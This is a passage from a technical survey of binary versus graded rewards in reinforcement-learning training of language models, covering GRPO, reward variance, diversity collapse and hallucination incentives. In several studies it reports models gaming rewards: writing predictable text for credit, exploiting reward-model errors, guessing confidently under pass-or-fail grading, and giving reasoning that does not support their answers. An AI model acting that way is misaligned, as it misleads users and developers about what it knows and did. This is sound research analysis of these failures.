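Their remedy sets a minimum for the baseline. If the group's average falls below the lowest score that counts as correct, here 0, the algorithm subtracts 0 instead of the average, so the wrong verdict gets −1. Otherwise it subtracts the average as usual, and good answers are scored relative to one another. After training on code, the modified method did slightly better than GRPO on mathematics (an average of 61.7% against 60.2%) and slightly worse on code (65.5% against 67.1%).

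Garg and colleagues' view that a failure should never get a positive advantage seems too strong. When every program in a group fails, partial credit can help only by favouring some failures over others. A dog trainer likewise rewards a five-second stay on the way to a full minute. Rewarding failures works if the higher-scoring ones lead toward success, which program C does not.

Training can also make a correct answer less likely when the reward adds other qualities to correctness, as *GDEPO* (2026) proves. Say a correct answer earns 1 point and good style earns up to 1 more. If four answers score 1.9, 1.9, 1.1 and 0.3, their average is 1.3, so training makes the third answer less likely even though it is correct.

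### Why a reward with little spread teaches slowly

Algorithms that don't divide by the spread have the opposite problem, because tiny gaps between scores produce tiny updates. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time such training needs for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to $1/\sqrt[3]{v}$, where $v$ is the variance of the scores among answers the model is likely to write. If the variance is a thousandth as large, this minimum time is ten times as long.

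Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks two answers correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model that scores a poor answer 0.500, a fair one 0.501 and an excellent one 0.502 is perfectly accurate, but training on those scores barely changes the policy because the differences are so small.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used a strong reward model's scores as the true measure of quality. They trained five imperfect reward models and made a sixth by compressing the true scores without changing their order. The sixth ranked every pair correctly, but its scores had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. It raised true quality more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one imperfect reward model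 worked better than the true scores, which had a variance of 0.26.

This advantage may not last. With longer training, the policy's true quality levelled off sooner under imperfect reward models and could fall as the policy learned to exploit their mistakes. The main experiments also used RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other attempts but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. If a reward model shrank all the differences between scores by the same factor, GRPO's division would restore them, but it would also magnify any noise by that factor. A reward model whose scores vary little therefore produces slow updates without the division and noisy ones with it.

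Binary rewards vary little when a task is far too hard or too easy for the model. Their variance is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% but only about 0.01 at a pass rate of 1%. A weak model that rarely passes a test suite can therefore learn almost nothing from it, even when a stronger model learns quickly from the same tests.

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that a wider spread of rewards helps when it separates better answers from worse ones, but does harm when it separates equally good answers.

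### How much information does one attempt give?

One bit is the information in a fair coin flip. A binary reward carries at most that much, and less when the outcome is predictable. If the chance of a pass is $p$, the average information is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This gives 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.81 at 25%, 0.08 at 1%, and nothing if the model never passes.

Rewards carry little information in total. *sft v rl* (2025) reports a calculation by the researcher John Schulman that 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems yield at most 320,000 bits of reward information, or 40 kilobytes. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls the success of this training puzzling, since an attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and may earn only a single pass or fail at the end. Ordinary training on text, by contrast, gives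 feedback on every token.

Part of the explanation may be that the reward sets only the sign and size of each update, while the text of the attempt supplies the detail. A model that can already write good attempts may need only a few bits of information from the reward to start producing them more often.

Some practical evidence supports the low count. Schulman found in experiments that reinforcement learning works about as well when it trains only a small add-on to the model, called a LoRA adapter, as when it trains all the weights. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* also recommends small adapters, because each attempt provides roughly one bit of information. These results are consistent with a signal that takes little room to store, but they don't show that a richer reward would teach more.

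A graded reward can carry more information than a binary one. If the reward is the number of tests a program passes out of 25, it has 26 possible values, from 0 to 25, and carries at most 4.7 bits. In practice it carries less, because some scores are much more common than others.

The extra bits help only if they concern the quality of the answer. If a coin flip decides whether an answer scores 0.50 or 0.51, the score carries one bit about the coin and none about the answer's quality, yet GRPO turns it into advantages as large as those it gives for right and wrong answers. Accurate information can also mislead, as program C's 21 passed tests do.

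### Many best policies, or one

Even a perfect checker does not determine how a model should divide its probability among correct answers. Dymetman (2026) illustrates the consequences in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* with a prompt that has five possible answers. The starting model gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18 to the three correct answers, and 0.25 to each of the two wrong ones.

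A model earns an average reward of 1 whether it always gives the first of the three correct answers, alternates between the first and second, or uses any other mixture of the three. Infinitely many policies therefore earn the same reward, and the one training reaches depends on its starting point and on chance.

A KL penalty for drifting from the starting model breaks the tie. If $\beta$ is the penalty's weight, $a(y)$ is the starting probability of answer $y$ and $r(y)$ is its reward, the best policy is

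$$q(y) = \frac{a(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} a(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

The penalized optimum multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Under a binary reward, all correct answers get the same factor, so they keep their relative shares. With $\beta$ at about 0.455, the penalized optimum in this example is correct 90% of the time. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of a wrong answer also approaches zero, and the probabilities of the correct answers approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which is the starting model's distribution restricted to correct answers. Mroueh shows that GRPO's division also preserves the relative shares, because it changes the factor equally for all correct answers.

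A graded reward gives a very different result. Suppose the first answer earns 1.1 instead of 1, perhaps for slightly better style.

| Answer | Starting model | Binary reward, $\beta$ near 0 | Bonus of 0.1, $\beta$ = 0.1 | Bonus of 0.1, $\beta$ = 0.05 | Bonus of 0.1, $\beta$ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 10% | 20% | 40% | 65% | 97% |
| 2 (correct) | 22% | 44% | 33% | 19% | 1% |
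| 3 (correct) | 18% | 36% | 27% | 16% | 1% |
| 4 and 5 (wrong) | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bonus multiplies the first answer's odds relative to the other correct answers by $e^{0.1/\beta}$, which is 7.4 at a KL weight of 0.05 and 148 at 0.02. With no KL penalty, the best policy gives only the first answer. If that answer is better, this may be what the developer wants. But reward models often give different scores to equally good answers, which is called oversensitivity, and training then discards good answers for no reason.

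GRPO can strengthen this effect further because it divides by the spread of rewards in the group. When every attempt is correct, only the bonus differs, and the division cancels out its size, so a bonus of 0.001 has as much effect as one of 0.1. GRPO then in effect treats the first answer as a pass and the other two as failures.

### How variety can disappear under a binary reward

A binary reward's ideal policy keeps all the correct answers, but training may not reach it. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies for the five-answer prompt. One is correct 93% of the time and gives the correct answers in the ideal proportions. The other is correct 98% of the time but gives the third answer 88% of the time. When the KL weight is below about 0.064, the second policy scores higher on the objective, because its five extra percentage points of correctness outweigh its greater distance from the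 starting model.

This matters if a model can't represent the ideal policy exactly. Producing every correct answer in the right proportions may require coordinating many choices, which is harder than repeating one memorized answer. Dymetman shows this with a toy model that writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. The model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first symbol when it writes the last. At a KL weight of 0.2, it wrote 000, 111 or 222 in 97% of cases, and at 0.1 it wrote 000 alone in 97% of cases. The ideal policy would give about half its probability to the six other correct sequences.

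The collapse had some benefit, because the toy model had too little memory to be both accurate and varied. It could get much closer to the ideal policy by one standard measure, but then only 39% of its sequences were correct.

Poor memory is only one cause of the collapse. When Dymetman let the toy model see both earlier symbols, it could represent the ideal policy, but it still collapsed when trained with a weak penalty. Starting from a policy trained under a stronger penalty greatly reduced the problem, so the result depends on the path of training as well as the objective.

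Dymetman presents the link to large language models as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. The prediction fits a pattern in several studies the paper cites. After training on binary rewards, a model's single attempts are correct more often, but its chance of at least one success in many attempts improves less, and sometimes falls below the starting model's. Kruszewski and colleagues, including Dymetman, got more variety by using a different distance measure, one that penalizes a policy for leaving out correct answers.

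### Clipped rewards in Atari games

Coarse rewards also changed what earlier learning systems pursued. In the 2010s, researchers at DeepMind trained agents to play dozens of Atari games with vastly different scoring scales. To use the same settings for every game, they clipped each reward to the range from −1 to 1. Atari points are whole numbers, so every gain became 1, every loss became −1, and a reward of 0 stayed 0.

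In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but clipping made both worth 1, so agents ate pellets and didn't chase ghosts. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt and colleagues, 2016) introduced Pop-Art, which adjusts the scale of the learning targets as the agent plays. This made clipping unnecessary, and the agent started chasing ghosts. Pop-Art applies a common scale across the game instead of rescaling each small group of attempts, so a ghost still counted for at least 20 times as much as a pellet.

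## Which signal gives better results on new tasks?

In theory, a graded reward lets GRPO learn from groups in which every attempt fails, and a binary reward stops it from learning distinctions that don't matter. Only experiments can show which effect is more important, and different experiments measure different kinds of improvement. A model can do better on new problems of the kind it trained on, such as other school word problems. It can improve in a different domain, such as physics after training on mathematics, which researchers call transfer. Or its coverage can grow, meaning that it solves more problems at least once when given many attempts at each. Training can improve one of these while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

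### Changing the grading and little else

The cleanest comparison is a side experiment by Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) in *Knowing When to Ask*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to answer questions with the help of a search engine and Python code. One version earned 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The other earned a graded score for the words that the two answers shared, called token-level F1:

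$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer, and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. If the reference is "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart" and the model answers "Mozart", $P$ is 1, $R$ is 1/3 and the score is 0.5, which is reasonable partial credit. But the wrong answer "13.4 million" also scores 0.5 when the reference is "18.4 million".

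Kumar and colleagues then tested both versions by exact match on 500 questions from each of five question sets. The average was 48.2% after training on F1 and 48.0% after training on exact match. F1 raised accuracy on factual questions, from 40.4% to 41.6% on HotpotQA and from 21.1% to 22.9% on MuSiQue, which both require combining several facts. But it lowered accuracy on school arithmetic and on FinQA, a set of questions about financial tables, where one wrong digit makes an answer wrong. MuSiQue and FinQA were the only sets not in the training data, so the graded reward helped with unfamiliar questions on MuSiQue but hurt on FinQA.

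This experiment used PPO, which doesn't compare attempts within a group, so it is weak evidence about how well grading breaks ties between failures under GRPO.

*R3S* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to solve mathematics problems in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. Part of the training rewarded the model for translating problems well. It translated an English problem, then tried to solve the translation six times, reasoning in English. Under the binary reward, a translation earned 1 if at least one of the six attempts was correct and 0 otherwise. Under the graded reward, it earned 1 if accuracy on the translation was less than 0.2 below accuracy on the English original, 0.5 if accuracy was lower than that but above zero, and 0 if every attempt failed. The model scored 47.4% on a multilingual mathematics benchmark with the binary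 reward and 46.8% with the graded reward.

Liu and colleagues suggest that six attempts are too few to measure accuracy well. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a translation is perfect and the model solves the problem half the time in either language. The translation's graded reward would drop to 0.5 by chance about a fifth of the time. It would lose its binary reward only if all six attempts failed, which happens less than 2% of the time.

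Correcting errors in the binary reward made more difference than making it graded. At first, 31% of correct translations received a reward of 0, often because the model couldn't have solved the problem in English either. When the researchers trained translation only on problems the model could solve in English, that share fell to 5% and final accuracy rose from 44.1% to 45.8%.

A third comparison favours binary rewards by a much wider margin, but it is less informative. Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, compared four rewards for training Qwen3-4B on school word problems. The "hard" reward gave 1 for a correct answer, plus a small bonus for the right format. The "continuous" reward combined closeness to the right number with three other scores: how predictable the text was to a language model, how much it resembled reasoning (judged by length, step words and mathematical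 symbols), and whether the reasoning agreed with the answer. One hybrid shifted gradually from the hard reward to the continuous one, and the other did the reverse. Final accuracy was 40% for hard, 28% for continuous and 33% for each hybrid.

The continuous reward differs from the hard one in much more than granularity. The model quickly learned to write predictable text, which earned reward without making its answers more accurate. The score for correctness is also questionable, because an answer of 71 gets over 98% of the credit when the right answer is 72. Sahoo trained each model only once and tested it on only 100 problems, so each accuracy has a margin of error of nine or ten percentage points. In the abstract, Sahoo credits the hybrids with more stable training, but the continuous reward had the highest stability score.

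### Ranking only within right and wrong

A developer can use a checker and a graded score together. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) began by measuring the errors each makes on 750 answers to 250 mathematics problems. The answers were hard to check automatically, for example because the same answer can take several forms. The best checking program accepted 68% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, while the strictest accepted 10% of the correct ones. A reward model with a lenient pass mark accepted 92% of the correct answers, but also 46% of the wrong ones.

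Their method, HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), lets the checker decide which answers are right and uses the reward model only to rank answers that got the same verdict. The model being trained writes several answers to a problem, and the checker sorts them into right and wrong. The reward model scores them all. HERO then finds where each score lies between the lowest and highest scores with the same verdict, as a number $s$ from 0 to 1, and computes the reward:

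$$r_{\text{wrong}} = -\alpha + 2\alpha s \qquad r_{\text{right}} = (1-\beta) + 2\beta s$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how far the reward model can move an answer's reward from the usual 0 or 1. With both at 0.05, five answers with made-up scores would get these rewards:

| Checker's verdict | Reward model's score | $s$ | HERO's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 6 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Right | 2 | 0 | 0.95 |
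| Wrong | 5 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| Wrong | −3 | 0 | −0.05 |

The reward model alone would rank the wrong answer, which scores 5, above the right answer, which scores 2, whereas HERO ranks the right answer higher by 0.90.

That protection disappears when every answer fails. The rewards then range from −0.05 to 0.05, and standard GRPO scales these small differences up to the usual size. The reward model alone then determines what the policy learns from the group. This helps if the reward model scores nearly correct solutions above nonsense, but otherwise it does harm.

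HERO also gives each problem a weight between 0.5 and 2, which is higher when the reward model's scores for that problem vary more than usual. The paper's formula multiplies every reward for the problem by this weight. Standard GRPO then divides by the spread of those rewards, which would cancel the weight, so the weight can matter only if training applies it after the division or skips the division.

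Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems at a time. They tested it on four benchmarks that a program can grade and two with hard-to-verify answers, which GPT-4o compared with reference answers. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2% on the easily verified benchmarks and 47.1% on the hard-to-verify ones.

| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-verify tests | Hard-to-verify tests |
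|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Reward model | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| | Checker | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| | HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |
| Hard to verify | Reward model | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| | Checker | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| | HERO | 56.8% | 56.5% |
| Half of each | Reward model | 55.1% | 54.0% |
| | Checker | 56.1% | 58.9% |
| | HERO | 58.8% | 64.1% |

HERO had the best average in every set of comparisons, and its biggest gain was on hard-to-verify tests after training on easily verified problems. When the training problems were hard to verify, the checker rejected so many answers that training with it left the model slightly worse on the easily verified tests than before training. HERO and the reward model alone both avoided this drop, and the reward model came within 1.7 points of HERO on those tests.

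A second model, OctoThinker-8B, gave similar results. HERO's averages were 2.0 to 5.6 points above the better of the other two rewards, though it didn't score highest on every benchmark.

Further experiments tested the method with parts removed. The next table shows results after training on easily verified problems. The last column gives results on HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard-to-verify tests.

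| Where the reward model ranks answers | Easy-to-verify tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59.4% | 62.2% |
| Among right answers only | 60.3% | 65.2% |
| Among wrong answers only | 61.4% | 68.4% |
| Among both | 62.0% | 73.2% |

Ranking the wrong answers helped more than ranking the right ones, which fits the idea that grading is most useful for learning from failure. Removing the weights lowered the HardVerify-Math score from 73.2% to 69.4%. Letting the reward model move rewards by up to 0.2 instead of 0.05 lowered it to 68.6%. When half the training problems were hard to verify, a limit of 0.1 worked best, probably because the checker rejected every answer in more of the groups, which then depended on the reward model. HardVerify-Math has only 250 problems, so the 11-point gap between the first and last rows is convincing, but differences of three or four points are less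 so.

These results are good evidence for HERO, but they don't show that finer grading is better in itself. HERO adds a reward model that already encodes a lot of mathematical knowledge, so it changes the source of the reward as well as its granularity. Shuffling the reward model's scores among answers with the same verdict could separate the two effects. Training would still use graded rewards, but score differences among those answers would no longer reflect their quality.

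### A slope to climb

The best argument for graded rewards is that they let a model learn from partial progress when it can't yet succeed. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a project in which this argument was partly right. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. With a reward for correctness alone, the model's accuracy rose, levelled off around step 2,000 and stayed below that of Search-R1, a published 3-billion-parameter agent. The reward was nearly binary, and in many groups of attempts, every attempt passed or every attempt failed.

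Verma replaced it with F1, so that two imperfect answers could get different scores. The run stopped collapsing and accuracy rose somewhat. Verma calls this the most important fix, but also changed how GRPO scales its updates and discarded groups in which every answer got the same score. Because all three changes were made at the same time, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from F1.

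The agent still often answered from memory when it should have searched, or searched and then ignored what it found. Better guesses raised its F1 score just as better searches did. In a later run with F1 as the only reward, the agent collapsed into repeated, pointless searches, and Verma stopped the run at about step 600. Agents that were also rewarded for using what they found and penalized for needless searches kept learning.

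This failure isn't specific to graded rewards, since exact match also rewards a correct guess from memory. But F1 carries the added risk of rewarding wrong answers that share words with the right one, as it did with the financial figures, so a graded reward helps only if partial credit leads the system toward correct answers.

Verma recommends a binary reward when the task is truly pass-or-fail and the model already succeeds sometimes. A graded reward is better when every attempt fails, or when a program can measure the distance to the goal. The best example is finding an object in a picture. The model draws a box around the object, and its score is the area its box shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A higher score always means a better box. Few tasks have a measure that good. For example, the share of tests a program passes is a less reliable measure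 of the program's quality.

Verma's project also shows that other factors can matter more than the reward. Letting the agent take up to four turns per question raised accuracy by about 15 points on questions that need several searches, because the model could already do such searches but had been running out of turns. Scores also varied with the size of the test. One version of the agent scored 66.7% on about 36 questions from a trivia set and 55.6% on 500 from the same set. The gaps of 0.2 and 0.6 points between binary and graded rewards are too small, compared with errors of that size, to be a reason to prefer either.

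### Learning from eight problems

Binary rewards can produce broad improvement from very little data, but only in some models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen and Llama models under three conditions that weakened the supervision. In the first, the models had few training problems, sometimes only eight. In the second, some of the reference answers were wrong. In the third, there were no reference answers, so the reward depended on either the model's confidence in its answer or whether the answer matched the one it gave most often.

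The researchers tracked when the training reward saturated, meaning that it first reached 99% of its maximum. This is how three models did when they trained on eight mathematics problems:

| Model | Steps until saturation | Gain on new mathematics problems (MATH-500) | Gain on science problems (SCP-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points | 10.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points | 7.0 points |
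| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points | 3.9 points |

The gains in the table are from before saturation. Further training added at most 1.5 points on MATH-500. Llama reached the full reward fastest and gained least, which suggests that it had memorized the eight answers.

Saturation time is a useful warning sign but not an exact measure, since the ordinary Qwen model saturated sooner than the mathematics version yet gained slightly more on MATH-500. The models also started from different points, because Llama had already learned to follow instructions and the Qwen models hadn't. Part of Qwen's gain may therefore have come from learning to present answers properly.

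The other handicaps also affected some models more than others. To make noisy rewards, the researchers replaced some correct reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Most models still did well when 30% of the answers were wrong. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong, while Llama got worse with 50% wrong. Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with wrong answers as with right ones, another sign of memorization. When there were no reference answers, rewarding the most common answer worked only for the Qwen models with extra mathematical training, and rewarding confidence eventually ruined every model.

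Llama failed even though its answers were more varied than Qwen's, which suggests that too little exploration was not the cause. The difference was in how faithful the reasoning was, meaning whether the written steps supported the final answer, as judged by a second language model. In mathematics, many of Llama's correct answers came after reasoning that didn't justify them.

The checker evaluates only the final answer, but the training update makes the whole text more likely. When good reasoning led to the answer, training strengthens steps that can help with other problems. But if the model recalled or guessed the answer and wrote unrelated steps around it, training strengthens the recall and the irrelevant steps, which are useless elsewhere.

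Faithfulness alone didn't predict success in every domain. In science, nearly all the models' correct answers had faithful reasoning, and on puzzles about graphs (networks of points and links), a Qwen model and a Llama model were about equally faithful. The models differed there in the variety of their faithful answers.

To test the cause, Rahman and colleagues prepared the base version of Llama-3.2-3B in different ways before reinforcement learning. They first trained some versions on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then trained every version on the same 43,500 problems, with either full worked reasoning or only the final solutions. Worked reasoning made the model more faithful, delayed saturation and led to real gains from eight problems. The extra mathematical text wasn't enough without worked reasoning, but the two together gave the best results under all three handicaps.

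This is fairly strong evidence that preparation determines what a binary reward can teach, but weaker evidence that faithfulness is the reason. The worked examples contained almost four times as much text as the bare solutions and also taught the model to reason at length, which could help even if faithfulness didn't matter.

### New abilities, or old ones more often?

Coverage is usually measured by pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, that chance is

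$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model can become more accurate on single attempts and still lose coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. Suppose it solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Its average accuracy is 10%, but its chance of solving each problem at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16) is 81%. If training makes it solve one problem every time and the other never, its average accuracy rises to 50% and its average pass@16 falls from 81% to 50%.

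The comparisons differ in which kinds of improvement they tested:

| Study | New problems of the same kind | Different tasks or domains | Coverage | Compares binary with graded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Yes | Two question sets left out of training | No | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Not for this comparison | No | Yes |
| Sahoo | Yes | No | No | Yes, with other changes |
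| Tao and colleagues | Yes | Answers that are harder to verify | No | Yes, with a different judge |
| Rahman and colleagues | Yes | Between mathematics, science and graph puzzles | Up to 16 attempts | No |

In the eight-problem experiments, Rahman and colleagues found that pass@4, pass@8 and pass@16 all rose along with single-attempt accuracy. In the studies Dymetman cites, by contrast, coverage rose less than single-attempt accuracy or fell. These findings can both be true, because a loss of coverage might appear only with far more than 16 attempts.

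Higher pass@16 doesn't prove that the models gained new abilities. They trained only on problems they had already solved between 1 and 15 times out of 16. The science test in the table above used problems that two of the models had each solved exactly once in 16 tries. Making rare successes more common raises every score in this experiment, even if the model gains no new abilities.

The transfer results also seem to come more from existing ability than from new learning. After training on eight graph puzzles, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21 points on MATH-500. Eight puzzles can't teach that much mathematics, so the model probably knew most of it already and became better at using it. Verma likewise concludes that reinforcement learning mostly improves abilities a model already has.

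The translation experiment gives some evidence the other way. A third of its English problems had an initial accuracy of zero. During training, the share of problems that a 4-billion-parameter model solved at least a third of the time rose from about 48% to about 90%. If the zero-accuracy problems were spread evenly through training, the model must have learned to solve many of them. But it was training on these problems, so it may have memorized some answers. Also, an accuracy of zero over a limited number of attempts doesn't mean that success was impossible.

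None of the direct comparisons between binary and graded rewards measured coverage, so they can't show whether grading helps a model solve problems it never solved before. A good graded reward should help most on those problems, because GRPO learns nothing from a binary reward when every attempt fails.

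## Does pass-or-fail grading teach a model to guess?

If a language model doesn't know someone's birthday, it can guess a date or admit that it doesn't know. The usual binary reward gives 1 for the right date and 0 for everything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong date. A random guess is right one time in 365, so guessing scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Such plausible falsehoods are called hallucinations. The paper proves that under pass-or-fail grading, "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the possible answers.

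GRPO can teach a model to guess even if the model doesn't know how its answers are scored. Suppose one of eight attempts is a lucky guess and the other seven are a mix of wrong guesses and admissions of ignorance. The lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, so training discourages admitting ignorance as strongly as answering wrongly. This would rarely happen with birthdays, because eight random guesses all miss about 98% of the time, and then every advantage is zero. Most of the pressure to guess should come from questions where guesses often succeed, such as multiple choice. Whether the model then invents birthdays too depends on how widely the habit generalizes.

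### Charging for wrong answers

Guessing stops being the best strategy if wrong answers cost enough. Let a right answer earn 1, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer lose $t/(1-t)$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. For a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this case, but their formula gives 3.)

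| Chance of being right | Average reward if wrong answers cost nothing | Average reward if wrong answers cost 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |

Kalai and colleagues want each test question to include the confidence threshold for answering. Otherwise, a model that often abstains and one that rarely does could both be following reasonable strategies, and their ranking would depend on a penalty that wasn't in their instructions.

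"Why Language Models Hallucinate" mainly criticizes benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular ones it examines use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". If two models know the same things and only one guesses when unsure, the guesser scores higher, so developers who want high scores have a reason to prefer it. The argument about the incentive is convincing, but it isn't a training experiment, and a developer can train with one scoring rule and report results under another. Hallucinations also begin before any reinforcement learning. The paper argues that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, the model should already get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage.

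A graded score can encourage guessing too. The tenth benchmark, WildBench, rates answers from 1 to 10, and Kalai and colleagues suspect its rubric may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a similar point about preference rewards. People often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn the same preference.

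### Do binary rewards make models less truthful?

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) argue that binary rewards cause factual errors in three other ways. When right answers are rare, most attempts produce no update and a few produce a large one, which makes training unstable. The model also has to keep trying varied answers to find a right one, and many of those will be false. Finally, a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no update, so it can keep giving it.

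The first and third problems explain why a model might fail to improve, but not why it would become less truthful. Li and Ng also note that their analysis applies to any bounded reward, so it isn't really a case against binary rewards specifically.

The paper's evidence is also mixed. DeepSeek-R1 gave truthful answers to 45% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, compared with 53% for DeepSeek-V3, which had less reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was more truthful than its ordinary model GPT-4o on all three of the paper's tests. The worst results came from small models that had only imitated R1's written reasoning. One with 7 billion parameters scored 7% on TruthfulQA, compared with 37% for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. Imitating long reasoning may therefore cause much of the loss in truthfulness, whatever reward is used.

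Li and Ng's remedy keeps the binary reward for the final answer and adds a check on every sentence of the reasoning. A sentence scores 1 if the supplied evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. Training therefore encourages supported sentences even when the final answer is wrong. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B picked the true answer from a pair 83% of the time, up from 48%, and it improved more than it did when only the final answer was rewarded. The extra reward has three values instead of two, but it is also given more often and uses evidence that the answer check does not.

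### Rewarding honest confidence

A fixed penalty requires the developer to choose a threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid that choice by having the model state its confidence $q$, from 0 to 1, along with its answer. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The model earns the usual binary reward and loses the squared error of its confidence. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right:

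| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The model does best by stating its true chance of being right. In general, the average reward for an answer with probability $p$ of being right works out to

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term disappears when the model is honest, and the first grows with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

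Statisticians call a score with this honesty property a proper scoring rule, and the squared-error version is the Brier score. Not every proper scoring rule would work here. If the penalty were the logarithmic score instead, a model that gave an answer with a 50% chance of being right and honestly stated 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It could earn 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. With the squared-error penalty, the honest answer earns 0.25 on average, so it beats the deliberately wrong one.

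This reward doesn't stop the model from guessing, because an answer with a 5% chance of being right still earns slightly more on average than one that is certain to be wrong. But it also rewards the model for attaching "5%" to the answer, so the reader can decide whether to use it.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward and with the ordinary binary one. They measured calibration error, roughly the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

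| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, binary reward | Accuracy, with confidence | Calibration error, binary reward | Calibration error, with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other question sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other question sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

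On HotpotQA, the binary-trained model was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the error it would get by reporting 100% confidence in every answer. The model was also overconfident before training. Binary training lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37 and made it much more accurate there, but on the six other question sets the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

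A second model, trained to judge the binary-trained model's answers, also gave good confidence estimates, with a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other sets, but this required running two models. Just telling the binary-trained model to reason about its uncertainty helped little, with an error of 0.34 on HotpotQA. Even the best method had a calibration error of about 0.2 on unfamiliar questions, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. Later work such as *RL-ARC* (2026) adopts the new reward's combination of correctness and squared error.

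### When "I don't know" counts as a pass

A binary reward can also reduce hallucinations if it defines a pass differently. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave an answer a reward of 0 if a language model found any contradiction between it and documents retrieved from the web, and 1 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earned 1.

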